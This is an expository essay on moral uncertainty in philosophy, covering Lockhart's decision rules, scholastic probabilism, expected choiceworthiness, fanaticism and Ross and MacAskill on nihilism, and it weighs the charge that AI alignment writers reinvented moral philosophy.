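# Moral uncertainty research and the charge that AI alignment writers reinvented moral philosophy

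## The reinvention charge and the problem of moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are true, rather than about matters of fact. For example, a shopper might know all about a hen's life, including whether she lived in a cage, and still not know whether eating her is wrong. Philosophers who study the problem ask how such a person should act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the problem has had sustained attention only since the American philosopher Ted Lockhart published a book on it in 2000. Much of the best-known work since then comes from Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, William MacAskill and their colleagues at Oxford.

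These Oxford philosophers moved in the same circles as the first writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions or values. Critics accuse those writers of rediscovering ideas from moral philosophy without knowing or citing the sources. Moral uncertainty is a good test of this charge because people close to alignment worked on a question that already had a philosophical literature.

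### The setting

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006. In early 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well, and moved his posts there. The long series he wrote in those years is known as the Sequences, and the people who gathered around the two blogs call themselves rationalists. Effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, took shape in the same period, partly in Oxford, where Ord and MacAskill helped start it. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord also worked. The institute studied threats to human survival from 2005 until it closed in 2024. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety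 research began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and effective altruism has heavily influenced it.

"Alignment-adjacent" here describes people who shared institutions, forums or readers with alignment researchers, whether or not they wrote about AI. MacAskill and Ord fit the description, but Lockhart does not. The label is loose enough to cover both philosophers with university posts and bloggers who had never taken a philosophy course.

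Anyone who plans for a very capable AI system must decide what it should aim at, and moral philosophers have not agreed on a theory that would settle the matter. A designer who picked the wrong theory could spread the mistake very widely. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who concludes that designers should stop looking for the correct theory and look for principles that suit people with differing but reasonable beliefs. Another response is to give some weight to each of several theories. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad) argues for a "parliamentary" approach to alignment, related to Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament, in which delegates for rival theories bargain and vote. Effective altruists had a more immediate reason to care about moral uncertainty, because how much to spend on farm animals,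 or on people who will live centuries from now, depends on unsettled moral questions.

### The charge

"Why I Am Not A Rationalist", a post on the blog Almost Diamonds, made the charge bluntly. Its author argued that scholars build on the work of other scholars, and that people who skip that work will keep recreating its basics, including the errors. She wrote of rationalists: "They think but they don't study." About ten years later, a sympathiser sought to collect examples. Arepo (2024) described a common criticism that the community's concepts "have close analogies that have been better studied in academic literature", and proposed an open database to test it, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?*.

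Vishwanath and Slavkovik make a related complaint from academic computer science. They compare alignment with machine ethics, a field whose researchers try to build ethical theories into machines, and call alignment's connection with ethics "rather weak". In their account, alignment researchers responded to disagreement among moral theories by looking to political philosophy and the social sciences for ways of finding consensus. This charges alignment researchers with neglecting ethics, which they could do without reinventing it, so the comparison supports the reinvention charge only indirectly.

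Better evidence came from Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, when he set out to match the Sequences with academic work. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia*, found that Yudkowsky's theory of what moral language means had much in common with existing theories in analytic philosophy. His strongest example was timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of rational choice for agents whose decisions others can predict. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had been publishing a closely related theory since 2003. Both men represented the choice as a diagram of causes and effects, added a node for the agent's process of deciding, and had the agent maximise expected utility over the possible values of that node. Muehlhauser did not think Yudkowsky had come across Spohn's work before writing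 his own.

Yudkowsky, a very influential author, objected that Muehlhauser had overstated the similarities, since the arguments and the exact conclusions differed. But he did not deny the general practice of reinventing ideas. On another occasion he defended it, arguing that some ideas are easier to reinvent than to look up and adapt, so his own statements partly support the charge.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who became a regular LessWrong contributor, answered the Almost Diamonds post in *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes*. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" lists scholarship as the eleventh virtue, that a Muehlhauser post on productivity had 57 journal citations, and that a fifth of the rationalists over 35 in a community survey had doctorates. This is a fair reply to the claim that rationalists do not read, but it does little against the narrower claim about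 philosophy, because someone can read a lot of research without reading any ethics. One of Alexander's commenters suggested that the criticism applied better to the movement's practice than to its professed values.

The replies to Arepo show how easily the accusation of reinvention can itself be mistaken. One participant in *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?* listed the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count morally, as a copy of ideas from psychology. Another answered that the philosopher Peter Singer had introduced the term in 1981 and that moral philosophers had used it ever since. A different reply distinguished reinventing an idea from renaming it. LessWrong writers use "conservation of expected evidence" for the principle that your current degree of belief must equal the degree of belief you expect, on average, to hold after seeing the evidence. Probability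 theorists know this as a case of the law of iterated expectations. If the LessWrong writers learned the theorem from a textbook and gave it a new name, they inconvenienced outsiders but did not reinvent anything.

People who make the charge rarely specify how much they are claiming. The strong version is that alignment-adjacent writers always reinvented moral philosophy when they wrote about it, either because they didn't know the earlier work or because they didn't credit it. The weak version is that they typically did. A single case in which such writers knew the earlier literature, cited it and added to it refutes the strong version but only qualifies the weak one. Refuting the weak version would take a fair sample of cases, and moral uncertainty is not obviously a fair sample, since several of the people who worked on it had doctorates in philosophy and careers that depended on journal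 publication.

### Three simple rules

Two technical terms recur in the literature. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 0.6 in a theory thinks it somewhat more likely to be true than false. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option, expressed as a number where the theory allows one.

A diner must choose between meat and tofu, and she divides her credence between two theories. On theory 1, animals do not matter morally, and meat is slightly better because she enjoys it more. On theory 2, animals matter a great deal.

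| | Credence | Meat | Tofu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 8 |
| Theory 2 | 0.4 | −100 | 8 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −34 | 8 |

Under My Favourite Theory, you follow the theory in which you have the highest credence. The diner's favourite is theory 1, so she eats meat. The rule is easy to apply, and she never has to compare one theory's numbers with another's. Its drawback, as the table shows, is that she disregards a 40 per cent chance of doing something terrible for the sake of a small pleasure.

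The rule's result also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose theory 1 comes in two versions that disagree only about whether promises to the dead are binding, and she gives each version 0.3. Theory 2, at 0.4, is now her favourite, so she should order tofu, although she has not changed her mind about animals. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, counted two views as versions of one theory only if they could never disagree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this way of counting, a person may give her favourite theory less than 1 per cent of her credence. Gustafsson withdrew his support in 2022 for a different reason. Someone who follows the rule through a series of choices can end up with a sequence that is worse in expectation, on every theory she takes seriously, than an available alternative.

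Under My Favourite Option, the diner chooses whatever is most probably permissible across all her theories. The result depends on how demanding theory 1 is. If it requires the best option, meat is permissible with probability 0.6 and tofu with probability 0.4, so she eats meat. If it allows any harmless meal, tofu is permissible on both theories, so she eats tofu. The rule avoids the splitting problem because it adds together the credences of two versions of theory 1 that agree about meat. But it can produce cycles. Suppose three theories with equal credence rank options A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three theories favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. A person who trades one option for another by this rule will keep trading indefinitely, and may pay for each trade.

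Neither rule takes into account how much better or worse an option is. The philosopher Frank Jackson published an example in 1991 that shows why this matters, although it concerns doubt about facts. A doctor can treat a skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it, or with drug B or drug C. One of those two would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe drug A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug and she would therefore reject it if she chose the option most likely to be best. If a full cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0, while drug A has 90.

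Maximising expected choiceworthiness extends this reasoning to moral doubt. For each option, multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by your credence in that theory, and add up the results:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here EC(A) is the expected choiceworthiness of option A, C(T₁) is your credence in theory 1, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on theory 1. You should choose the option with the highest EC. For meat, EC is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. For tofu, it is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 8 = 8. So the diner orders tofu, even though she thinks meat is probably the better choice.

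### The common scale and the problem of huge stakes

The sum assumes that the two theories measure choiceworthiness in the same unit, and nothing in the theories guarantees this. If we divide theory 2's figures by 100, meat scores −1 and tofu 0.08. Meat is still wrong according to theory 2, and the ratio between the two scores is unchanged. But meat now has an expected choiceworthiness of 5.6 and tofu about 4.8, so the diner should eat meat. The answer changes once theory 2's figures are divided by more than 36. The recommendation therefore depends on an intertheoretic comparison, which compares how much is at stake according to different moral theories.

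The numbers in the meal example at least look comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case, in which you can save five people by killing one. You are evenly split between utilitarianism, on which only total welfare counts, and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. Expected choiceworthiness depends on whether four extra deaths are worse on the first theory than a forbidden killing is on the second. It is hard to see what could make either answer true, given that at least one of the theories is false. Some philosophers think this problem defeats the whole approach. Most of the technical work on moral uncertainty since 2000 consists of attempts to solve or avoid it.

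Even with a common scale, the rule is open to fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence dominates a decision because its stakes are enormous. Suppose the diner moves 0.001 of her credence from theory 2 to a strange third theory on which eating soya is an outrage worth −1,000,000 and eating meat is neutral. The expected choiceworthiness of tofu falls to about −992, against about −34 for meat. Under this rule, she should now order meat because of a doctrine she thinks has one chance in a thousand of being true. A still stranger doctrine with larger stakes could reverse the verdict again.

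She can avoid fanaticism in two standard ways, and both have drawbacks. She can ignore very small probabilities, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and many small risks add up to a large one. Or she can cap how much can ever be at stake, but then saving a person's life may count for less merely because she has already saved others. Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism, though unattractive, may be harder to avoid than it looks.

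### Four tests

Any of these ideas might be a reinvention, and four questions help to decide the matter case by case:

1. Was there earlier work on the same question?
2. Did the later writers cite it?
3. Did the result pass peer review, in which specialist referees assess a work before publication?
4. Did philosophers outside the group respond?

The critics describe cases where the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no, and timeless decision theory is one such case. A missing citation does not show whether a writer was ignorant of the earlier work or careless. A citation added afterwards, like those Muehlhauser supplied for the Sequences, does not prove much either. The relevant test is whether the earlier work affected the argument.

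Peer review is relevant to the charge because referees can send back a manuscript that ignores the literature. Comments on a blog post come after the post is public, and its author may disregard them. Referees miss things, and a good idea can spend years on a blog, so journal publication is evidence of contact with the field and nothing more. The fourth question is a check against a group whose members mainly cite one another. A hostile reply from a philosopher with no ties to Oxford or LessWrong is stronger evidence here than a friendly citation from a colleague, since it shows that someone with no stake in the work thought it worth refuting.

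## Ted Lockhart's decision rules and the work that preceded them

Lockhart wrote the first modern book on moral uncertainty, but Catholic theologians had argued about a version of the problem centuries earlier. A priest who heard confessions had to judge whether a penitent had sinned, and the authorities he consulted often disagreed. If they disagreed about whether a merchant could charge interest on a certain kind of loan, the priest still needed to know what to tell a merchant who had charged it.

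Late medieval theologians mostly gave cautious answers. Tutiorists, from the Latin for "safer", told people to choose the course that could not be a sin whichever opinion was true. Probabiliorists, from the Latin for "more probable", let a person follow the lenient opinion only if it was the more probable one. But in a commentary on Thomas Aquinas published in Salamanca in 1577, the Dominican friar Bartolomé de Medina held that a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. This became known as probabilism. According to the *Catholic Encyclopedia*, it applies only to questions about whether an act is lawful, and the lenient opinion must be "solidly probable". Mausbach, in *Catholic Moral Teaching*, connects it with the legal maxim *lex dubia non obligat* (a doubtful law does not bind).

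An opinion was then called "probable" if good arguments or respected authors supported it, so two contradictory opinions could both be probable, and theologians did not put a number on either. Some seventeenth-century authors abused this standard by counting an opinion as probable merely because somebody had printed it and Rome had not condemned it. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal ridiculed the practice in his *Provincial Letters* of 1657, in which Jesuits can find an author to excuse almost anything. According to *Catholic Moral Theology, 1550–1800*, critics in Belgium and France began attacking probabilism as lax around 1650, and stricter doctrines then spread through the Church.

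A modern example from Barry and Tomlin's *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility* (2016) shows how the three doctrines differ. Sue is pregnant and 51 per cent confident that abortion is permissible. She thinks that if it is wrong, it is about as bad as murder, and she is sure that carrying the pregnancy to term is permissible. The theologians' own views on abortion aside, probabiliorist reasoning would permit Sue to have one, but not if her confidence fell to 49 per cent. Probabilist reasoning would permit it in either case, provided the arguments for permission are solid. Tutiorist reasoning would forbid it, since she has an alternative that carries no risk of sin. None of these doctrines involves multiplying the gravity of a wrong by its probability, as Lockhart eventually did.

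### Papers before 2000

Analytic philosophers wrote little on moral uncertainty before Lockhart's book. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) name two early papers, one that Lockhart published in 1977, more than twenty years before his book, and one by Edward Gracely from 1996.

Newberry and Ord consider Gracely's paper the more important of the two. Gracely defended a variant of My Favourite Theory. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, counts him among the opponents of "moral hedging", which means letting a choice reflect both how likely each theory is and how strong the reasons are on that theory. Gracely argued mainly that nobody can compare the amounts at stake on different theories, a comparison My Favourite Theory doesn't require. James Hudson had raised the same difficulty in 1989 and drawn the same sceptical conclusion about hedging.

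Lockhart's book depended on solving the problem that has occupied most later writers. Both the problem and an argument that it had no solution were already in print when the book appeared.

### Choosing the act most likely to be permissible

In *Moral uncertainty and its consequences*, Lockhart (2000) argues that moral philosophers had failed to address how people should decide when they do not know what is right. His first rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose an action with the highest probability of being morally right, meaning permissible. He also discusses My Favourite Theory, a name Barry and Tomlin take from him.

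Lockhart applied the rule to abortion. Almost everyone agrees that a woman may carry a pregnancy to term, but whether she may end it is among the most disputed questions in ethics. Sue is certain that continuing her pregnancy is permissible and 51 per cent confident that abortion is, so the rule requires her to continue. It would require the same if she were 99 per cent confident, because she would still be less than certain that abortion is permissible. Lockhart accepted this conclusion. Weatherson (2002), reviewing Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in *Mind*, explained the method's appeal. People who disagree about whether abortion is wrong might still agree about what someone in doubt should do, so an ethicist could give practical advice without first settling the dispute.

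The same reasoning applies well beyond abortion. Weatherson pointed out that hardly anyone thinks eating tofu curry might be immoral, so by this reasoning a person with any doubts about eating sirloin should give it up. Barry and Tomlin give a harder case, about charity. Sue receives $30,000. She is 99 per cent confident that she may spend it as she likes, and gives 1 per cent credence to Peter Singer's view that she must give it all away. She thinks that even if Singer is right, keeping the money would be only a minor wrong. The rule still requires her to give it all away, because only that option is certain to be permissible.

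Lockhart replied that some people also have credence in theories on which such generosity is wrong, because it neglects their duties to themselves and their families. Suppose Sue moves 2 per cent of her credence to a theory of this kind. Giving everything away is now 98 per cent likely to be permissible and keeping the money 99 per cent, so she need not give it all away. This reply helps only people who have some credence in such a theory, and Barry and Tomlin doubt that everyone does. They add that most theories of this kind would still let a comfortably off person give away the great majority of a windfall. They also describe choices in which the rule requires a drastic option because it is the only one that every theory permits, even though no theory requires it.

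### Degrees of rightness

Lockhart did not believe in a firm line between right and wrong acts. He argued that if acts can be more or less right, a rational person maximises expected rightness, which is an early form of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Another of Barry and Tomlin's cases, in which ten people are drowning, shows the effect of the change. In the table, 0 means that an act is permissible, and negative numbers show how wrong an act is.

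| | Only consequences matter (credence 0.51) | Harming is worse than failing to help (credence 0.49) | Expected rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a bystander and save ten | 0 | −20 | −9.8 |
| Mildly harm a bystander and save eight | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Harm nobody and save nobody | −20 | 0 | −10.2 |

Under the first rule, Sue kills the bystander because that act is the most likely to be permissible. Under the second, she inflicts the mild harm. She is certain that this is wrong, but each alternative has about a one-half chance of being ten times worse. Barry and Tomlin think she clearly should inflict the mild harm.

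Degrees of rightness do not solve the problem of charity, however. If every permissible act scores 0, giving all the money away has an expected rightness of 0 and keeping it has one slightly below 0, so Sue must still give away everything. A rule could avoid this result by allowing for supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond what duty requires, and letting a person decline them even under uncertainty. But Lockhart argued against supererogation, holding that the right act and the best act are the same. Barry and Tomlin object that this view is too controversial to build into a rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, since some of the theories those people take seriously will include supererogation.

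Lockhart added two refinements. He argued that a person who cannot calculate which act has the highest expected rightness, perhaps because she does not know her own credences precisely, should choose the act most likely to have it. He also argued that people should assess whole courses of action rather than each act separately. Weatherson thought neither change affected the central philosophical issues, but the second matters for the principle Lockhart used to put theories on one scale.

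### The Principle of Equity among Moral Theories

Expected rightness is meaningless unless the theories share a unit of measurement. Lockhart proposed setting this unit separately for each choice. His Principle of Equity among Moral Theories assigns the same maximum degree of rightness to each theory's best available option and the same minimum to each theory's worst. If all the options are equally right according to a theory, they all get the maximum.

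MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the principle with two theories that have equal credence.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Expected rightness | Theory 2 after rescaling | Expected rightness after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

Option C narrowly wins on the original numbers because theory 2 has the larger figures. When both theories are rescaled to run from 0 to 10, B wins because it is nearly the best option on each. B seems a sensible compromise if theory 2's original figures were larger only because of an arbitrary choice of scale.

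The principle works less well when there are two options and the theories disagree. Each theory then gives the maximum to one option and the minimum to the other, so an option's expected rightness depends only on the probability that it is the better one. The diner choosing between meat and tofu should therefore order the meat after all. Lockhart had moved to expected rightness to account for how wrong an act might be, but in choices between two options, the Principle of Equity makes it give the same answers as the rule he started with.

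Andrew Sepielli, then a doctoral student at Rutgers University, raised a similar objection in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, published in *Ethics* in 2006. He argued that the principle is implausible because it treats theories equally even when much more is at stake according to one of them. He also asked how Lockhart could represent theories that include supererogation, or theories on which one consideration always takes priority over another. Despite these doubts, he found the book largely convincing.

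Sepielli's objection becomes more serious when a person faces more than one choice. For example, a council leader might have credence 0.6 in theory P, on which only effects on people matter, and 0.4 in theory A, on which only effects on animals matter. She must first choose a menu for the town's schools and then decide what to do about the budget. Each theory's figures are on its own scale, and the last column applies the Principle of Equity with a scale from 0 to 1.

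| Choice | Option | Theory P (0.6) | Theory A (0.4) | Expected rightness under the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Meat | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Menu | Vegetarian | 0 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Budget | Build a children's ward | 100 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Budget | Repaint the dog kennels | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Budget | Close the hospital | −900 | 0 | 0 |

The menu matters little on theory P and a great deal on theory A, but she has more credence in theory P, so she chooses meat. In the budget, closing the hospital would be so bad on theory P that the difference between the ward and the kennels takes up only a tenth of that theory's scale. On theory A the same difference takes up the whole scale, so she repaints the kennels. Her two decisions together score 1 on each theory, whereas a vegetarian menu and a children's ward would have scored 100 on each.

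Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, sets out the general faults behind results like this. The ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. For example, if nobody could close the hospital, the ward would beat the kennels by 0.6 to 0.4. Comparisons between theories are also inconsistent, since one point on theory P is worth 100 points on theory A in the first choice, but 1,000 points on P are worth one point on A in the second. The principle can therefore lead a person to a course of action that is worse than an available alternative on every theory she takes seriously. Tarsney considers this one of several fatal drawbacks.

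Lockhart's advice to assess whole courses of action offers a partial defence. If the council leader treats the menu and the budget as a single choice among six combinations, she rescales each theory only once. The vegetarian menu with the children's ward then comes first, with an expected rightness of about 0.995, against 0.54 for meat with the kennels. But she has to foresee both decisions when she makes the first, and complete protection would require her to treat the rest of her life as one choice. The scale would also still depend on which options were open to her. Sepielli considered, but did not endorse, a scale set by the best and worst conceivable acts. That scale would stay constant from one choice to the next, but he noted that most consequentialist theories have no best or worst conceivable act, because a better and a worse outcome are always possible.

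The last of Sepielli's four objections is that the principle is arbitrary. Lockhart expected readers to suspect that he had invented it only to make his method workable. He compared it to a democratic election, in which every vote counts equally however strongly the voter feels. Sepielli answered that even if theories deserve equal treatment, equalising the best and worst options is only one way to provide it, and one could equalise the best and the average instead. The comparison with voters is also doubtful, because theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so nobody is wronged if a theory has less influence when little is at stake according to it.

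MacAskill and his co-authors agree with most of this, but defend the idea of equal influence for cases in which there is no fact about how two theories compare. Even there, they reject Lockhart's version and instead equalise the variance, or spread, of each theory's scores. They also point to a precedent in economics, a close relative of Lockhart's principle that Amartya Sen discussed thirty years before Lockhart in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). This rule compares people's preferences by scoring each person's worst alternative 0 and best alternative 1. Sen doubted that it was especially fair, since other rules were just as symmetrical, which is also the main objection to Lockhart's principle.

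### Who read the book before 2006

Lockhart's book was not obscure. Oxford University Press published it, and two leading philosophy journals, *Mind* and *Ethics*, reviewed it. But few philosophers seem to have built on it at first. Barry and Tomlin's list of noteworthy work on moral uncertainty includes only one item published between the book and 2006, Weatherson's review. Weatherson mainly objected that a good person cares about her friends, not about rightness in the abstract. *Ethics* did not publish Sepielli's review until six years after the book appeared.

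Barry and Tomlin's list covers only highlights and may omit minor papers, but other evidence also suggests that the field was small. As late as 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the topic at length. Someone who took up moral uncertainty in 2006 could probably have read the whole modern literature in a week or two. The earlier work was also easy to find, so later writers had little excuse for missing it.

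### How philosophers lost sight of the scholastic debate

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty usually describe it as a new subject. Tarsney (2017) opens *Rationality and Moral Risk* by saying that philosophers have only recently studied it systematically, and Barry and Tomlin write much the same. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, agrees but adds in a footnote that late medieval scholastics were deeply engaged with it. Newberry and Ord write that the problem has been studied for a few decades, apart from "a localised flowering among Catholic theologians".

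That phrase makes the earlier debate sound much smaller than it was. *Scholastic Approaches to Reasonable Disagreement* ranks the seventeenth-century controversy among the most extensive and bitter of the early modern era, and says the participants wanted a general framework for disagreement between competent judges on moral and other questions. MacAskill and his co-authors, by contrast, describe the subject as what to do when Church Fathers disagreed. They cite Medina, Pascal and the later theologian Alphonsus Liguori in a footnote, but set the debate aside to keep their book focused. The same footnote refers readers to Sepielli's 2010 doctoral dissertation, which spends about six pages on the debate and its relevance to the modern one.

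A change in the meaning of "probability" may explain some of the neglect. According to *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy*, quantitative ideas of probability replaced the scholastic notion in the eighteenth century. A philosopher trained in modern decision theory could come across a treatise on probable opinions and not recognise its subject as his own.

By 2010 at least one specialist had examined the scholastic debate, and others later cited it, but it had little effect on their arguments. If reinvention means returning to a question without using the earlier answers, academic moral philosophers did this too, and the debate they made little use of was far larger than the one Lockhart started. The charge fits them less well if reinvention means producing the same answers again. Lockhart's first rule does repeat an old idea, since it gives the tutiorist verdict whenever some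 option is certain to be permissible. But the three scholastic doctrines contain no counterpart to expected rightness or to the problem of finding a common scale for it.

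## Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli on comparing moral theories

In 2006 the journal *Ethics* published two pieces on moral uncertainty, Sepielli's review of Lockhart and a long article by Jacob Ross. Ross argued that a person deciding what to do can set aside any theory on which nothing matters, however plausible she finds it. Sepielli later looked for a better way than Lockhart's equity principle to compare the stakes on different moral views.

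Ross and Sepielli both trained in philosophy at Rutgers University in New Jersey. According to the Rutgers list of dissertations, Ross finished his, "Acceptance and practical reason", in 2006 under Larry Temkin. Sepielli finished his in 2010 under Ruth Chang. Ross took his first degree at Toronto, and his university page lists him as an associate professor at the University of Southern California. Sepielli came to Rutgers from Princeton and Yale Law School, and has taught at Toronto since 2009. His 2021 CV lists only one Oxford post, a visiting professorship in 2019.

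Neither appears to have had ties to AI safety when he wrote. Ross's article came out a few months before Overcoming Bias opened, and neither man's list of publications includes anything on AI. Sepielli had corresponded with Toby Ord by 2008, but Ord's contribution was to point out a flaw in his proposal. The links between Rutgers and Oxford formed after Ross's article. Hilary Greaves took her doctorate at Rutgers in 2007 and Nick Beckstead, who studied under Temkin, took his there in 2013, and both went on to work at Oxford among effective altruists.

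### Accepting a theory without believing it

Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, discusses theories that seem to make ethical questions unimportant. According to nihilism, no act is better or worse than any other. According to some kinds of relativism, no ethical theory is better than any other. Philosophers usually answer such views by arguing that they are false. Ross instead asks whether someone who finds them plausible should act on them.

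Ross's answer depends on a distinction between believing a theory and accepting it. Ross distinguishes thinking a theory true from accepting it, which means using it as a basis for deciding what to do. For example, a walker who thinks a snake is probably harmless may still act as if it were dangerous and step around it. Her belief about the snake should depend on the evidence alone, but what she assumes when choosing her path should also depend on what would happen if she were wrong.

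Suppose a driver passes an injured dog. She is almost sure that nothing matters, but she has a little credence in a theory on which suffering matters.

| | Credence | Take the dog to a vet | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering matters | 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0.5 | 0 |

The first row adds the same amount to both options, so it cannot change their order, even if her credence in that theory were 0.9999. Stopping for the dog does some good if suffering matters and loses nothing if nothing matters. Ross calls theories of this kind absolutely deflationary and concludes that we must reject them as guides to action, whatever their probability.

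Other theories are only relatively deflationary, meaning that they see smaller differences between options than their rivals do. For these, probability matters, and Ross multiplies a theory's probability by its "disparity", the gap in value between the best option and the rest. Say the driver now has credence 0.8 in a theory on which only people matter, and driving on is better by 1 because a friend is waiting for her. She has credence 0.2 in a theory on which taking the dog to a vet is better by 10. The products are 0.8 and 2, so she should accept the second theory, even though she thinks it is only a quarter as likely. She should switch to the first only if her credence in the second falls below one in eleven.

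This gives the same answer as maximising expected choiceworthiness when there are two options, but it may not when there are three. The driver could also phone an animal rescue service, which would take a minute and do nearly as much good as the trip to the vet. Phoning is second best on both theories, so she would never choose it if she only asked which theory to accept, but it could easily have the highest expected choiceworthiness. Ross's framing suits his argument against nihilism better than it suits cases where the best option may be a compromise between theories.

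### MacAskill's reply

The zeros in the driver's table represent the view that both options are equally good. But a nihilist may hold the more radical view that no option is better than, worse than or equal to any other. In that case no number, including zero, belongs in the row.

Ross's conclusion can still hold if the driver relies on a dominance principle, under which you should choose X over Y if at least one theory you take seriously favours X and none favours Y. The trip to the vet meets this condition. In "The Infectiousness of Nihilism" (*Ethics*, 2013), MacAskill argued that the principle conflicts with more plausible principles and leads to preference cycles. For example, a cycle can arise when a city has money for only one of three projects. Its council takes three theories seriously, and on each theory one project cannot be compared with the other two.

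| | Concert hall | Wetland | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 2 | 1 | no comparison |
| Theory 2 | no comparison | 2 | 1 |
| Theory 3 | 1 | no comparison | 2 |

Theory 1 favours the concert hall over the wetland, and neither of the other theories favours the wetland, so the council should prefer the concert hall. By the same reasoning, it should prefer the wetland to the clinic because of theory 2, and the clinic to the concert hall because of theory 3, which makes its preferences circular.

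A weaker principle avoids the cycles. Under it, the council should choose X over Y if some theories favour X and all the others rate the two exactly equal. But this principle doesn't work against the radical nihilist, who denies that any two options are equal. Only the stronger version of dominance would defeat nihilism, and that version produces cycles.

MacAskill's second point causes trouble well beyond Ross's article. Take someone who is 99 per cent sure that saving lives matters.

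| | Credence | Save 1,000 people | Save nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving lives matters | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Radical nihilism | 0.01 | undefined | undefined |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | undefined | undefined |

A weighted average with an undefined term is itself undefined, however small the weight, so the nihilist's row "infects" the whole calculation. Less extreme theories have the same effect. On some views, human welfare and the natural environment are both valuable, but no amount of one can be compared with any amount of the other. Almost anything a person does has some chance of helping one and harming the other, so if she gives such a view any credence, the expected choiceworthiness of nearly all her options is undefined. This result was awkward for MacAskill too, since he favoured the expected-choiceworthiness approach.

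In their 2020 book, MacAskill and colleagues treat the problem as manageable when theories leave only some comparisons open. Their example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person who could become either a clarinettist or a philosopher. An outstanding career in music may be better than a mediocre one in philosophy, but two excellent careers can't be ranked against each other. They suggest filling in the missing comparisons in every way that fits the theory, and ranking one option above another only if it ranks higher in every version. They accept that some pairs would stay unranked.

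Radical nihilism is harder to handle because it is compatible with any assignment of values to the options. One assignment could give saving nobody a value of 1,000,000. At a credence of 0.01, that adds 10,000 to the expected value of saving nobody, far more than the 990 from saving the thousand people, so neither option has the higher expected value under every assignment.

MacAskill has suggested reversing the order of the steps, so that we first work out what a rational person could choose if each theory were true, and only then combine the answers. If nihilism were true, she could choose anything. She is therefore 99 per cent sure that she should save the thousand people and 1 per cent sure that either choice would do, which is a clear case for saving them. This supports Ross's conclusion in a different way, but MacAskill acknowledges that a person who reasons like this may prefer A to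 B, B to C and C to A when she compares the options in pairs. He came to think that such cycles are tolerable, which weakens his first objection to Ross.

### Ross on fanaticism

Ross's method of weighing credences against disparities is open to fanaticism, a problem that MacAskill and his co-authors credit him with raising first. He gave two responses. One was to accept the result, which he called Pascalian after Pascal's argument that even a slim chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The other was that if the person has made a mistake, it is in giving so extreme a theory a more than infinitesimal credence.

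MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is therefore minus infinity, so he must let the ten people die.

Doug should arguably have some credence in absolutism. On the usual understanding, a credence of zero means that no evidence could ever change his mind, but some evidence should, such as all his intellectual peers coming to accept absolutism after long reflection. Even an infinitesimal credence looks overconfident, since Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, held absolutist views.

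Accepting the Pascalian result does not work either, because there is no definite result. Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. More generally, any option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, and the sum of plus infinity and minus infinity is undefined. This seems the stronger of their two objections, because even a person willing to accept any result of the calculation gets no advice from it.

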